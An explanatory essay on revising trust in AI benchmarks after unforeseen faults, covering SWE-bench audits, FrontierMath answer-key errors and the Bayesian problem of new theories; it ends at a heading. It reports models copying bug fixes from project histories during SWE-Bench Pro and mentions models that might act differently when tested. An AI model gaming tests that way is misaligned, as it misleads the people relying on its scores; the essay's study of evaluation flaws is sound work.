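# How to revise trust in an AI benchmark after an unforeseen failure

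## What a benchmark score assumes, and how Bayesian updating works

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, researchers and regulators use benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do, such as repair software or solve mathematical problems, and how safely they behave, such as whether they refuse to help with a crime. They use the scores to draw conclusions about how a system will perform outside the test. Those conclusions depend on assumptions about the test, many of them unwritten. When one of these assumptions turns out to be false in a way nobody had considered, it is hard to tell how much less people should trust the benchmark.

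Suppose a company wants a model that can fix bugs in its software. It chooses one that passed a well-regarded coding test, and six months later a researcher discovers that the answers to the test were in the model's training data. This possibility had never occurred to the company's engineers. They now have to decide what to believe about the model, which may still be a good programmer, since good programmers pass leaked tests too. They also have to decide how much to trust the test, which other firms still use, and the other tests they consulted before choosing the model. Something similar happened in February 2026, when OpenAI gave up on a coding benchmark that had become standard in model releases (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). By July, OpenAI had also retracted its recommendation of the replacement, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants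 new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

### From score to construct

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for large language models and treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Psychologists call the phenomenon a construct, meaning the property that a test is designed to measure. Most users care about the construct rather than the score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file taxes or teach children, and that they have no real interest in its result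 on any particular mathematical benchmark.

The theory of construct validity comes from psychological testing. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks can check later whether the high scorers did the job well. A psychologist with a test of anxiety has no such outside standard. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl proposed that the psychologist instead state a theory of what goes along with anxiety, use it to predict patterns in the scores, and check those predictions. For example, high scorers should seem tense to people who know them, and scores should have little to do with social class. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl also write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score can support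 one conclusion and not another, so whoever finds a fault in a benchmark has to ask which conclusions relied on the faulty part.

AI benchmarks often come with little evidence of this kind. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles in their review offered any. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings agreed as closely between benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, as between benchmarks for the same capability. This may be because models that are better at one thing are better at everything, but in that case the rankings alone cannot show that a "reasoning" benchmark measures reasoning in particular. Getting the same result every time doesn't show this either, because a perfectly repeatable score can still miss much of the construct, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out.

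### What has to be true of the test

A measurement assumption is something that must be true for a score to be evidence about the construct. A failure mode is one way such an assumption can be false. Almost every benchmark relies on at least five assumptions.

A benchmark score assumes that the answer key is correct. If five of a hundred answers in the key are wrong, a flawless mathematician scores 95. A model that scores 98 must have matched at least three of the wrong answers, which is a reason to investigate how it produced them.

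The scoring has to accept every correct solution. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks score at least partly by exact match. Exact matching is mostly harmless when the answer is a whole number, but risky when it is a sentence or a program. There are many ways to fix a bug, and a script that checks for one of them will reject the rest. A false failure occurs when a system that has the property fails, and a false pass occurs when a system that lacks it passes.

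The tasks have to be new to the system. If the tasks or their answers are in the model's training data, the benchmark is contaminated. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem in human testing, where pupils are coached for a test. A test that responds to coaching is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improves schoolwork, but a poor one if it improves only test-taking. Training data can have either effect, and the score alone doesn't show which. The risk is widespread, since 38.2% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

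A benchmark contains only a small sample of the problems it could have contained, so its tasks have to represent the construct. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that people can handle on paper. Bean and colleagues note that success on such problems would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers. The problem is harder for safety tests, because an evaluator who wants to show that a model is harmless must have covered every route by which it could do harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) includes routes that the evaluator never considered but the model might find.

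The system also has to behave in the test as it does elsewhere. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, collect evidence that small changes, such as rephrasing or reformatting a question or altering the model's settings, shift performance systematically, whereas theories of human testing assume that errors are random and average out. A system could also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, or behave better, than it otherwise would.

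The sample must also be large enough, and unlike the other requirements, this one can be met with more data. If the answers have leaked, a thousand extra questions would only make the evaluator surer of the wrong conclusion. Accurate records are not enough either. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines California's reports on how often self-driving cars under test disengage, or hand control back to a human. Even if every count is right, the counts do not rank the companies by safety, because each company chooses its own vehicles, roads and conditions. Similarly, when newer models score higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the cause could be greater ability or contamination. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that nobody can tell which without the responses to individual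 questions.

### Known error rates and unconsidered faults

Some faults an evaluator can allow for in advance. Many evaluators now use a language model to grade answers, and such a grader makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and also 30% of wrong ones. If the model under test is right half the time, the grader will on average mark 60% of its answers correct (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). An evaluator who knows the two rates can run the sum backwards, subtracting the 30% from the reported score and dividing by the difference between the rates:

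(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

Without the correction, the score is on average too high for every model whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for every model above it. The score remains usable with the correction, but dividing by 0.6 increases its chance error by two thirds. If an evaluator has to estimate the rates from a sample of human-graded answers, the uncertainty in those estimates also carries over to the corrected score.

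Even here, the result depends on an assumption outside the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether two peer reviews of a paper made similar points. It measured the model's error rates on a sample built around AI-written reviews, then applied the same rates to pairs of human reviews, which it calls "a plausible but untested assumption". Because the paper identifies this assumption, researchers can test it.

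Nobody had thought of the leaked answers. The engineers had no rate for them because they had no category to which a rate could belong. Good paperwork helps only so far with this. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends that evaluators write down, before the final test, exactly what they observed and which new cases they claim it for: not that "legal capability transfers to practice", for example, but that fewer than 3% of a system's memos on a defined type of Ontario employment question will contain a serious defect. Such statements make it much easier to see later what a fault has undermined. But the engineers could have filled in both forms honestly and still left out the leak. (Contamination is by now a familiar worry, and a careful evaluator today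 would have it on the list. In this example it stands for whatever is missing from the list of the person concerned.)

### Updating on a pass

Bayesian reasoning assigns a probability to each claim and gives a rule for changing it in light of evidence. The prior is the claim's probability before the evidence comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true. Under the rule, called conditionalization, the new probability of a claim H after learning evidence E is the old probability of H given E.

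Suppose the engineers' prior probability that the model is capable of the work is 0.5. They believe that a capable model passes the test with probability 0.9 and an incapable one with probability 0.1. Jo and Wilson describe a family of statistical models from educational testing in which a "slip" is a wrong answer from someone who has the skill and a "guess" is a right answer from someone who doesn't. Here each has probability 0.1. The model is either capable or not, and it either passes or fails, which makes four possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditionalization as setting the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplying the other probabilities by a common factor so that they again add up to 1.

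| Possibility | Before the result | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, passes | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Capable, fails | 0.05 | 0 |
| Incapable, passes | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Incapable, fails | 0.45 | 0 |

The pass raises the probability of "capable" from 0.5 to 0.9. The ratio between the two surviving possibilities stays at nine to one. The encyclopedia entry calls this preservation of ratios the essence of conditionalization. A pass is equally compatible with both possibilities, so it gives no reason to change their relative probabilities.

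The odds form of *Bayes' rule* is a shorter way to do this calculation. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so even odds become nine to one. Engineers with a sceptical prior of 0.1, or odds of one to nine, would have ended at even odds, a probability of 0.5.

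The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio, not on the pass rate alone. If incapable models also passed with probability 0.9, the ratio would be 1 and the engineers would learn nothing from a pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign is strong evidence that a model is safe. It is as strong as the evidence from roughly 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary test prompts that a model does harm once in two thousand prompts rather than once in a thousand. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both safe and unsafe models, the evaluator would learn nothing from its failure.

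The effects of independent test results also multiply, so modest tests can together produce very high confidence. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sets out a deliberately naive argument for the safety of an AI system. If a system with bad intentions would have an independent 1% chance of misbehaving on each input, about a thousand clean tests would lower the odds that the tested system has such intentions from even to less than one in 20,000. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that the system has no strategy and acts the same way in tests as in use. A system that misbehaves only after testing ends would pass all thousand tests.

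The engineers' calculation does not account for the possibility that the answers had leaked. Bayes' theorem in its usual form needs a list of hypotheses that exclude one another and whose probabilities add up to 1, and the four rows of the table already add up to 1. Logically, the third row includes a leak, since a leak is one of the ways an incapable model can pass, but the engineers chose the 0.1 in that row by thinking about lucky guesses. An incapable model that has memorised the answers passes nearly every time, so they would have chosen a different number if they had thought of such a model.

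More testing of the same sort would not have helped the engineers. Conditionalization removes possibilities and rescales those that remain, but it cannot add new ones. If the model had passed a second test with the same pass rates, whose answers had also leaked, the engineers would have multiplied the odds by nine again and put "capable" at about 0.99, applying the rule correctly both times. Philosophers call the difficulty of accommodating new possibilities the problem of new theories.

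### What the discovery puts in question

The claim about the model is the most pressing. The pass was the main evidence for it, and the leak weakens that evidence without showing that the model can't program. If the model has since done six months of good work on the company's own code, the engineers may have little reason to replace it.

The ranking of models can be more or less reliable than their scores. If every model had seen the answers, all the scores may be too high while the ranking is still roughly right. If only one model had seen them, its rank is suspect, but the others can stay in the same order.

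Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to report bad findings about a published test as a "stop sign," meaning that practitioners should not base final decisions on the test until somebody reconciles it with the construct. The engineers could accept that advice for future use of the benchmark and still keep the model.

A fault found in one benchmark is also evidence about others, because benchmarks can share the cause of a fault. Another benchmark whose tasks came from the same public websites could have leaked by the same route. The discovery is much weaker evidence of a leak in a benchmark whose makers have kept its tasks private.

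Finally, the engineers have learned that their list of things that could go wrong was too short. They still don't know what else is missing, but they have reason to trust the list less than before. The same people, thinking in the same way, will also choose the 0.9 and 0.1 for the next test they run.

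## Audits that changed what benchmark scores meant

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from real bug reports in twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code from before a human programmer fixed the bug, then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A script scores the patch with tests that came with the human fix. Some tests fail until the bug is fixed, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The patch must pass all of these tests, which the model is never shown.

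The design works only if tests written for one fix can judge every other fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a case where they can't. A user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings, and the project's programmers decided to phase the setting out. The test checks for the exact wording of a warning they agreed on in a discussion the model can't see, so a model that made the setting work would fail.

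To remove tasks like this, OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 of them. Three people labelled each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to discard it, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team assembled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder, and the score of GPT-4o, then a leading model, rose from 16% to 33.2%. Removing hard tasks would also raise scores, so OpenAI compared results among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores had risen within these groups too, most clearly among the easier tasks.

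The screeners answered two set questions about each task, whether its description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. Both faults lower scores. Screeners who thought the tests were too easy to satisfy could report this only in a free comment. OpenAI also warned in 2024 that models had probably trained on the tasks, which came from public web pages, but it did not estimate the effect.

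### The 138 tasks

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year earlier. To find out whether the tasks that models still failed were hard or broken, OpenAI selected 138 that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description, so a working patch that uses a different name crashes the test. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. In one case, the original human fix addressed three bugs and the tests checked all three, but the task described only one. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

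The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI audited tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, and such tasks are more likely to have bad tests because a test that rejects correct work makes even a good model fail. o3 reliably solved the other 362 tasks, which would be hard to do if their tests rejected correct solutions, so the 82 probably include most of the over-strict tests. The audit provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient, because models pass those easily and OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 passed reliably.

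The 82 bad tasks matter more at higher scores. A model that scores 50% fails 250 tasks, and at least 168 of those have no known fault. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95, and the 82 could account for most of them. OpenAI accordingly limited its verdict, saying that the benchmark had given a strong signal of progress after its release but had become unsuitable at current levels of performance.

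If no model could pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them came from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests for that task require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The patch may well have been good code, but an equally good programmer who had never read Django's release notes would have failed.

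OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests for each task, and used it to prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over fifteen turns to find out what they had memorized. OpenAI used a further model to check that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answers. All three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the changed line of code and its location in the file when given only the task's ID number.

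These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also reports that models did better on tasks they had seen, but it doesn't say by how many points, so nobody can tell how much of the last six-point rise came from skill and how much from memory. The published evidence is too weak to support OpenAI's statement that gains on the benchmark "increasingly" reflect exposure during training.

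### SWE-Bench Pro and the missing ceiling

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Deng, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had built it from 1,865 problems chosen to resemble commercial software work (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). They also added written requirements to each bug report to spell out what the tests would check. Scale AI promised a "contamination-resistant" test in its launch post, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). OpenAI's contamination check found fewer and milder cases than in the old benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

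In July OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were counted as broken. In the other, five engineers judged each task and counted 249. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, which OpenAI rounds to about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true number could be higher. The corresponding figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16%, though OpenAI chose the tasks for review differently in the two audits.

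Most of the faults made correct work fail, because the tests demanded unstated details or the instructions omitted a requirement or were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task whose description called for a single space where the hidden test expected two. OpenAI also found low-coverage tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an unfinished patch can pass.

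These findings appear to conflict with the scores. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count or 65.9% by the engineers'. Yet the top score on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks the agents flagged as broken, or at least 105 of the 249 the engineers flagged.

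Lenient tests explain part of this. The agents classified 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) as low-coverage, and the engineers classified about 69 (9.4%). A model that passed every low-coverage task and every sound task would score 77% by the agents' count and 75% by the engineers', both still below 80.3%.

Models can also guess some unstated requirements. A test that demands the name `get_annotation` rejects many good patches, but a model might still choose that name if it follows the project's naming conventions or reproduces it from training data. Such tests make a correct patch less likely to pass, but not certain to fail, and its chance of passing may grow as models get better at imitating a project's habits. OpenAI has not published a figure for how often models guess right.

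Many models tested on SWE-Bench Pro copied the solution to the bug they were asked to fix. Each project came with its full history of changes, including the later change that fixed the bug, so a model could read the fix with a single command. Models with internet access could also look it up on the project's website. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, of the AI code editor company Cursor, used an AI auditor to read all 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. When Jain removed the history, blocked most of the internet and reran the benchmark, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

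If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose answers it copied, its score would have dropped to about 32%. It fell only to 73.0%, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks. That score is also just under the limit of 75% to 77% that lenient tests allow, but to score that high without guessing or remembering anything, the model would have had to pass nearly every sound task and every lenient one. More likely, it guessed or remembered some hidden requirements, or reviewers called some workable tasks broken.

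Scores also depended on how developers ran the test. According to Wombatech, a site that compares benchmark results, the 80.3% belonged to Claude Fable 5 running on Anthropic's own software, while the best score on Scale AI's standard set-up in June 2026 was 59.1%, well below any ceiling. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tested GPT-5.4 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The model scored 50.5% with a plain command line and 54.7% with OpenAI's coding tool, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. When scores eight months apart come from different set-ups, part of the rise is therefore due to the change in set-up.

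### What copying did to rankings and trends

A leak helps only the models that look for the answer, whereas over-strict tests hurt every model that writes its own solution. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, by Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026), reports that closing the leaks cut GLM-5.2's score from 78.8% to 57.3%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's only from 50.0% to 49.1%. GLM-5.2's lead shrank from 29 points to 8. Zheng and colleagues then repaired 102 faulty tasks, which changed GLM-5.2's score by only about two points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by about one.

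Of those 102 tasks, 75 had tests that were too narrow and three had tests that were too easy to pass, whereas OpenAI counted 30 to 69 with tests that were too easy. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) points out that the repair by Zheng and colleagues started from reported problems. That may explain the difference, because people have a reason to complain when their correct patch fails but not when their poor patch passes.

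Copying also made progress look faster than it was. When Jain ran a sister benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, with the leaks open, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points. Closing the leaks reduced that lead to 6.0 points.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June, weeks before OpenAI's audit. The Decoder reports that the firm did so because of copying from the projects' histories. The order at the top of its ranking changed when it replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE, as OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Since DeepSWE has different tasks, the swap doesn't isolate the effect of copying. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that the index used DeepSWE only until October, and that the current version gives zero to attempts that look up the solution.

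Whether this leak counts as unforeseen depends on who was using the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that the original SWE-bench had the same problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research institute deleted the later history and cut off the network in its own runs of the older benchmark to prevent cheating. CAIS had done much the same for SWE-Bench Pro. A company that read only the published scores might not have known about the earlier problem or these precautions.

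### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. A program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. Few people can check such an answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the revision released on 12 June, in which Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, this percentage is a share of the entire benchmark.

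Errors of this kind work almost entirely against the models. The answers are specific numbers or formulas, and a model that reasons correctly has next to no chance of hitting a wrong one. Suppose that 42% of the stored answers are wrong and that the errors fall at random. A model able to solve 80% of the problems would score about 46%, and one able to solve 40% would score about 23%. Both scores are far too low and the gap between the models has nearly halved, but the better model is still ahead. (The real loss may have been smaller, as Epoch doesn't say that all 42% of the errors were fatal.)

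The revision reportedly raised one model's score on Tier 4, the hardest set, from 35% to 73%, with little change in the order of models. A rise that large is barely possible. On the old set of 50 problems, 35% is 17 or 18 correct answers. If the model had failed all seven of the problems that Epoch removed, their removal would raise its score to about 41%. Credit for all twelve corrected problems would raise it to about 69%. The remaining difference is two problems, which could be variation between runs. The model must therefore have lost credit on nearly every problem where the old answer key was wrong.

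Correcting a benchmark's answer key doesn't resolve other doubts about its scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so anyone comparing OpenAI's models with others on the benchmark still has to consider whether that access gave OpenAI's models an advantage.

### When the tests work as designed

A benchmark can also mislead when its tests work as intended. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked whether patches that pass SWE-bench Verified are good enough to use. It recruited four maintainers from three of the open-source projects in the benchmark. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automated tests, without knowing whether a human or a model had written a patch.

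Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and they approved 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests.

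The maintainers rejected some patches for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, problems the tests were never meant to catch. They rejected others for breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the bug, so these were false passes. The study's results therefore reflect both faulty tests and a gap between what the tests measure and what people thought they measured.

METR's findings weaken the claim that a model scoring 60% could take over 60% of a project's bug reports. METR does not claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work or that benchmarks are useless for comparing them. It notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after the first review, and that better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

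In METR's study, the maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports, and found a valid patch for only one report. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, where OpenAI found bad tests in most of the tasks it examined. The results could both be right, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a strong model struggled with, and a patch can be wrong even when its test is unfair. METR's sample is also so small that one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost one in five.

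The faults differed in which way they biased the scores and in which claims they left standing:

| Flaw | Effect on scores | Claims that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or instructions that cause correct work to fail (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro) | Too low; matters most near the top of the scale | Early progress on SWE-bench Verified, in OpenAI's view |
| Tests that accept unfinished work (SWE-Bench Pro) | Too high, on 4% to 9% of tasks | Failures on these tasks still count against a model |
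| Tasks and fixes in the training data (SWE-bench Verified) | Too high, by an unknown amount | Nothing definite about the size of the latest gains |
| Fixes available during the test (SWE-Bench Pro) | Too high, by anything from under 1 point to 21 points | Opus 4.8 can solve most of the tasks; GLM-5.2 leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by much less |
| Wrong answers in the key (FrontierMath) | Too low | The order of the models, reportedly |
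| Passing the tests taken to mean ready for use (SWE-bench Verified) | None; people read too much into the score | Comparisons between models, with caution |

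## Why Bayes' rule cannot take in a hypothesis nobody had considered

People drew conclusions from SWE-Bench Pro scores for months before learning that some models had copied the fixes. Bayes' rule only updates the probabilities of hypotheses already under consideration, so it gives anyone who had never thought of copying no way to revise those conclusions.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the difficulty with a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella, using one test strip per dish and assuming that the strips never err. She believes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five strips come out positive. The probability of that result is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen (0.01⁵) and about three in 10,000 for a careless one (0.2⁵). If she started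 with even odds, Bayes' rule gives odds of more than three million to one that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, in which case they would turn positive on any dish.

That is a reasonable suspicion, because contaminated strips would have given five positives every time. But the inspector can't express it in her probabilities, which cover only careful and careless kitchens.

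### What the rule needs

A Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to a fixed collection of propositions, which mathematicians call an algebra. If the algebra contains A and B, it also contains "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), divide conditionalization into two requirements. After learning E, a person must give E probability 1, and every probability conditional on E must stay as it was. Together these fix the new probability of any hypothesis H:

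P_new(H) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Bayes' rule sets the new probability of a hypothesis H, after evidence E, equal to P(H and E) / P(E), where both probabilities were assigned before E was observed. If H is outside the algebra, the set of propositions that were assigned probabilities, then P(H and E) does not exist and the formula has no value.

The probabilities of a careful and a careless kitchen already add up to 1, so the inspector might give contaminated strips a probability of zero. Bayes' rule could then never raise that probability. P(H and E) can never be larger than P(H), so if P(H) is zero, the new probability is zero too, however well H fits the evidence. A hundred more positive strips would leave the contamination hypothesis at zero and make the inspector even surer that the kitchen was careless.

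This is the problem of new theories. Strevens (2012) explains in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that a new theory needs a prior above zero before evidence can raise its probability, but the probabilities of its existing competitors already add up to 1.

### Mercury's orbit and the problem of old evidence

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem, and a related one about evidence, in the chapter *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980). His main example is the orbit of Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the sun, moves a little with each orbit, and nineteenth-century astronomers could not explain all of this movement with Newton's theory. About 45 arcseconds a century, give or take five, remained unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity implied a figure of 43. Physicists found this argument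 very persuasive, and Glymour conjectures that the British would not have mounted their 1919 eclipse expedition without it.

But by 1915 astronomers had known about the movement for over half a century. Call the movement M and the theory T. If physicists were certain of M, then P(M) was 1, and P(M given T) was also 1. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(T given M) = P(T) × P(M given T) / P(M) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

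Conditioning on evidence M that is already certain leaves the probability of the theory unchanged. A little doubt about M hardly changes this result. A physicist who gave M a probability of 0.99 and relativity a probability of 0.2 could raise the probability of relativity to at most 0.202 by learning M. Evidence that everybody already accepts therefore can't confirm a theory by conditionalization, although scientists constantly use such evidence to argue for their theories. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

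The two problems are easy to confuse, because people usually judge a new theory against evidence they already have. In the problem of old evidence, physicists have a probability for relativity but can't use M to raise it, whereas in the problem of new theories they don't yet have a probability for relativity. Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude that the problem of old evidence can't arise until somebody has solved the problem of new theories.

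Old evidence can sometimes be handled by using the probability it had before anyone knew it. Glymour accepts this for coin tosses. Someone who has seen two heads and a tail, and wants to know whether the coin is fair, can use the probability of that result before the tosses. This doesn't work for Mercury's orbit, because there was no clear point at which the anomaly became known. The early calculations relied on an approximation that nobody had proved sound, so the anomaly could have been a mathematical error. Astronomers grew more confident in it over decades, but this doubt was removed only in 1912, by a calculation that used a different method.

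Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style*, avoids the question of dates by asking how probable each theory by itself makes M, regardless of what anyone knows. General relativity makes M certain and classical theory makes it extremely improbable, so the likelihood ratio in favour of relativity is enormous. To turn this ratio into a probability, Howson still needs a prior for relativity that is not too small, which he bases on expert physicists' judgements of the theory's simplicity and unity. That may be enough for old evidence, but it gives physicists who had never heard of relativity no rule for changing their other probabilities to make room for it.

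### Garber's answer

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), argues that physicists, who already knew about M, learned in 1915 that general relativity entails it. Standard Bayesian theory leaves no room for such a discovery because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, as if a rational person knew all the consequences of every theory in advance. Garber relaxes this assumption by treating "T entails M" as a simple statement that a person can be unsure about.

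In Garber's numerical example, M is certain, and T and the statement that T entails M each have a probability of 0.4. The probability that both are true is 0.3. Learning of the entailment raises the probability of T to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, because the entailment is much more probable if T is true (0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75) than if T is false (0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17). With other numbers the probability of T could fall, and Garber admits that he can't say in any illuminating way when to expect a rise.

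Critics have found cases that this answer doesn't fit. Strevens notes that scientists sometimes design a theory to account for a known fact. They know from the start that the theory entails the fact, so the entailment is old evidence too, yet the fact still seems to support the theory. Howson objects that physicists have always taken the orbit itself to confirm relativity, whereas on Garber's account a logical fact confirms it.

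Even if Garber is right about Einstein, his calculation starts with a theory that already has a probability of 0.4. In a note, he assumes that a person can add a new hypothesis at any time and extend the old probabilities to cover it. This assumption fits his view of Bayesian reasoning, which he compares to a pocket calculator that a scientist loads with the hypotheses relevant to one problem, as opposed to a scientific robot that holds every possible hypothesis. The scientist can enter a longer list next time, but Garber gives no rule for getting from the old list's probabilities to the new one's. Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, traces this difficulty to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 proposed treating each decision as a small world, complete in itself. The theory works well within each small world but runs into difficulty when a person moves from one to another.

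### Old scores, new suspicion

A fault in a benchmark can raise both problems at once. Suppose a company's engineers knew SWE-Bench Pro only from its published scores, and had known for months that the best model passed 80% of the tasks. Then they hear for the first time that a model could read the fix in the project's history. Copying the fix would lead to high scores, so the scores seem to support the suspicion that models copied. But conditionalizing on the scores can't make copying more probable, because the engineers already give the scores a probability of 1. The engineers also had never considered copying, so it has no probability for any evidence to raise. Garber would say that they have now learned that copying would produce scores like these. Learning this could raise the probability of copying only if copying already had one.

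The engineers who chose a model because it passed a leaked test have one advantage over Einstein's contemporaries. The test result arrived on a particular day, and they had already settled how often capable and incapable models would pass, so they can return to what they believed the day before and redo the update. But to do that, they need the probability of a leak as of that day, and they had never assigned one.

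The engineers also know more than the inspector, who only suspects her strips, because a researcher has told them that the answers were in the training data. Conditionalization is meant for learning that something is true, but the engineers can't use it here without an earlier probability for the leak. To calculate how probable it is that the model is capable, given that it passed and that the answers had leaked, they need their old probability of "capable, passes and leaked", and they have none.

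### Splitting possibilities and adding them

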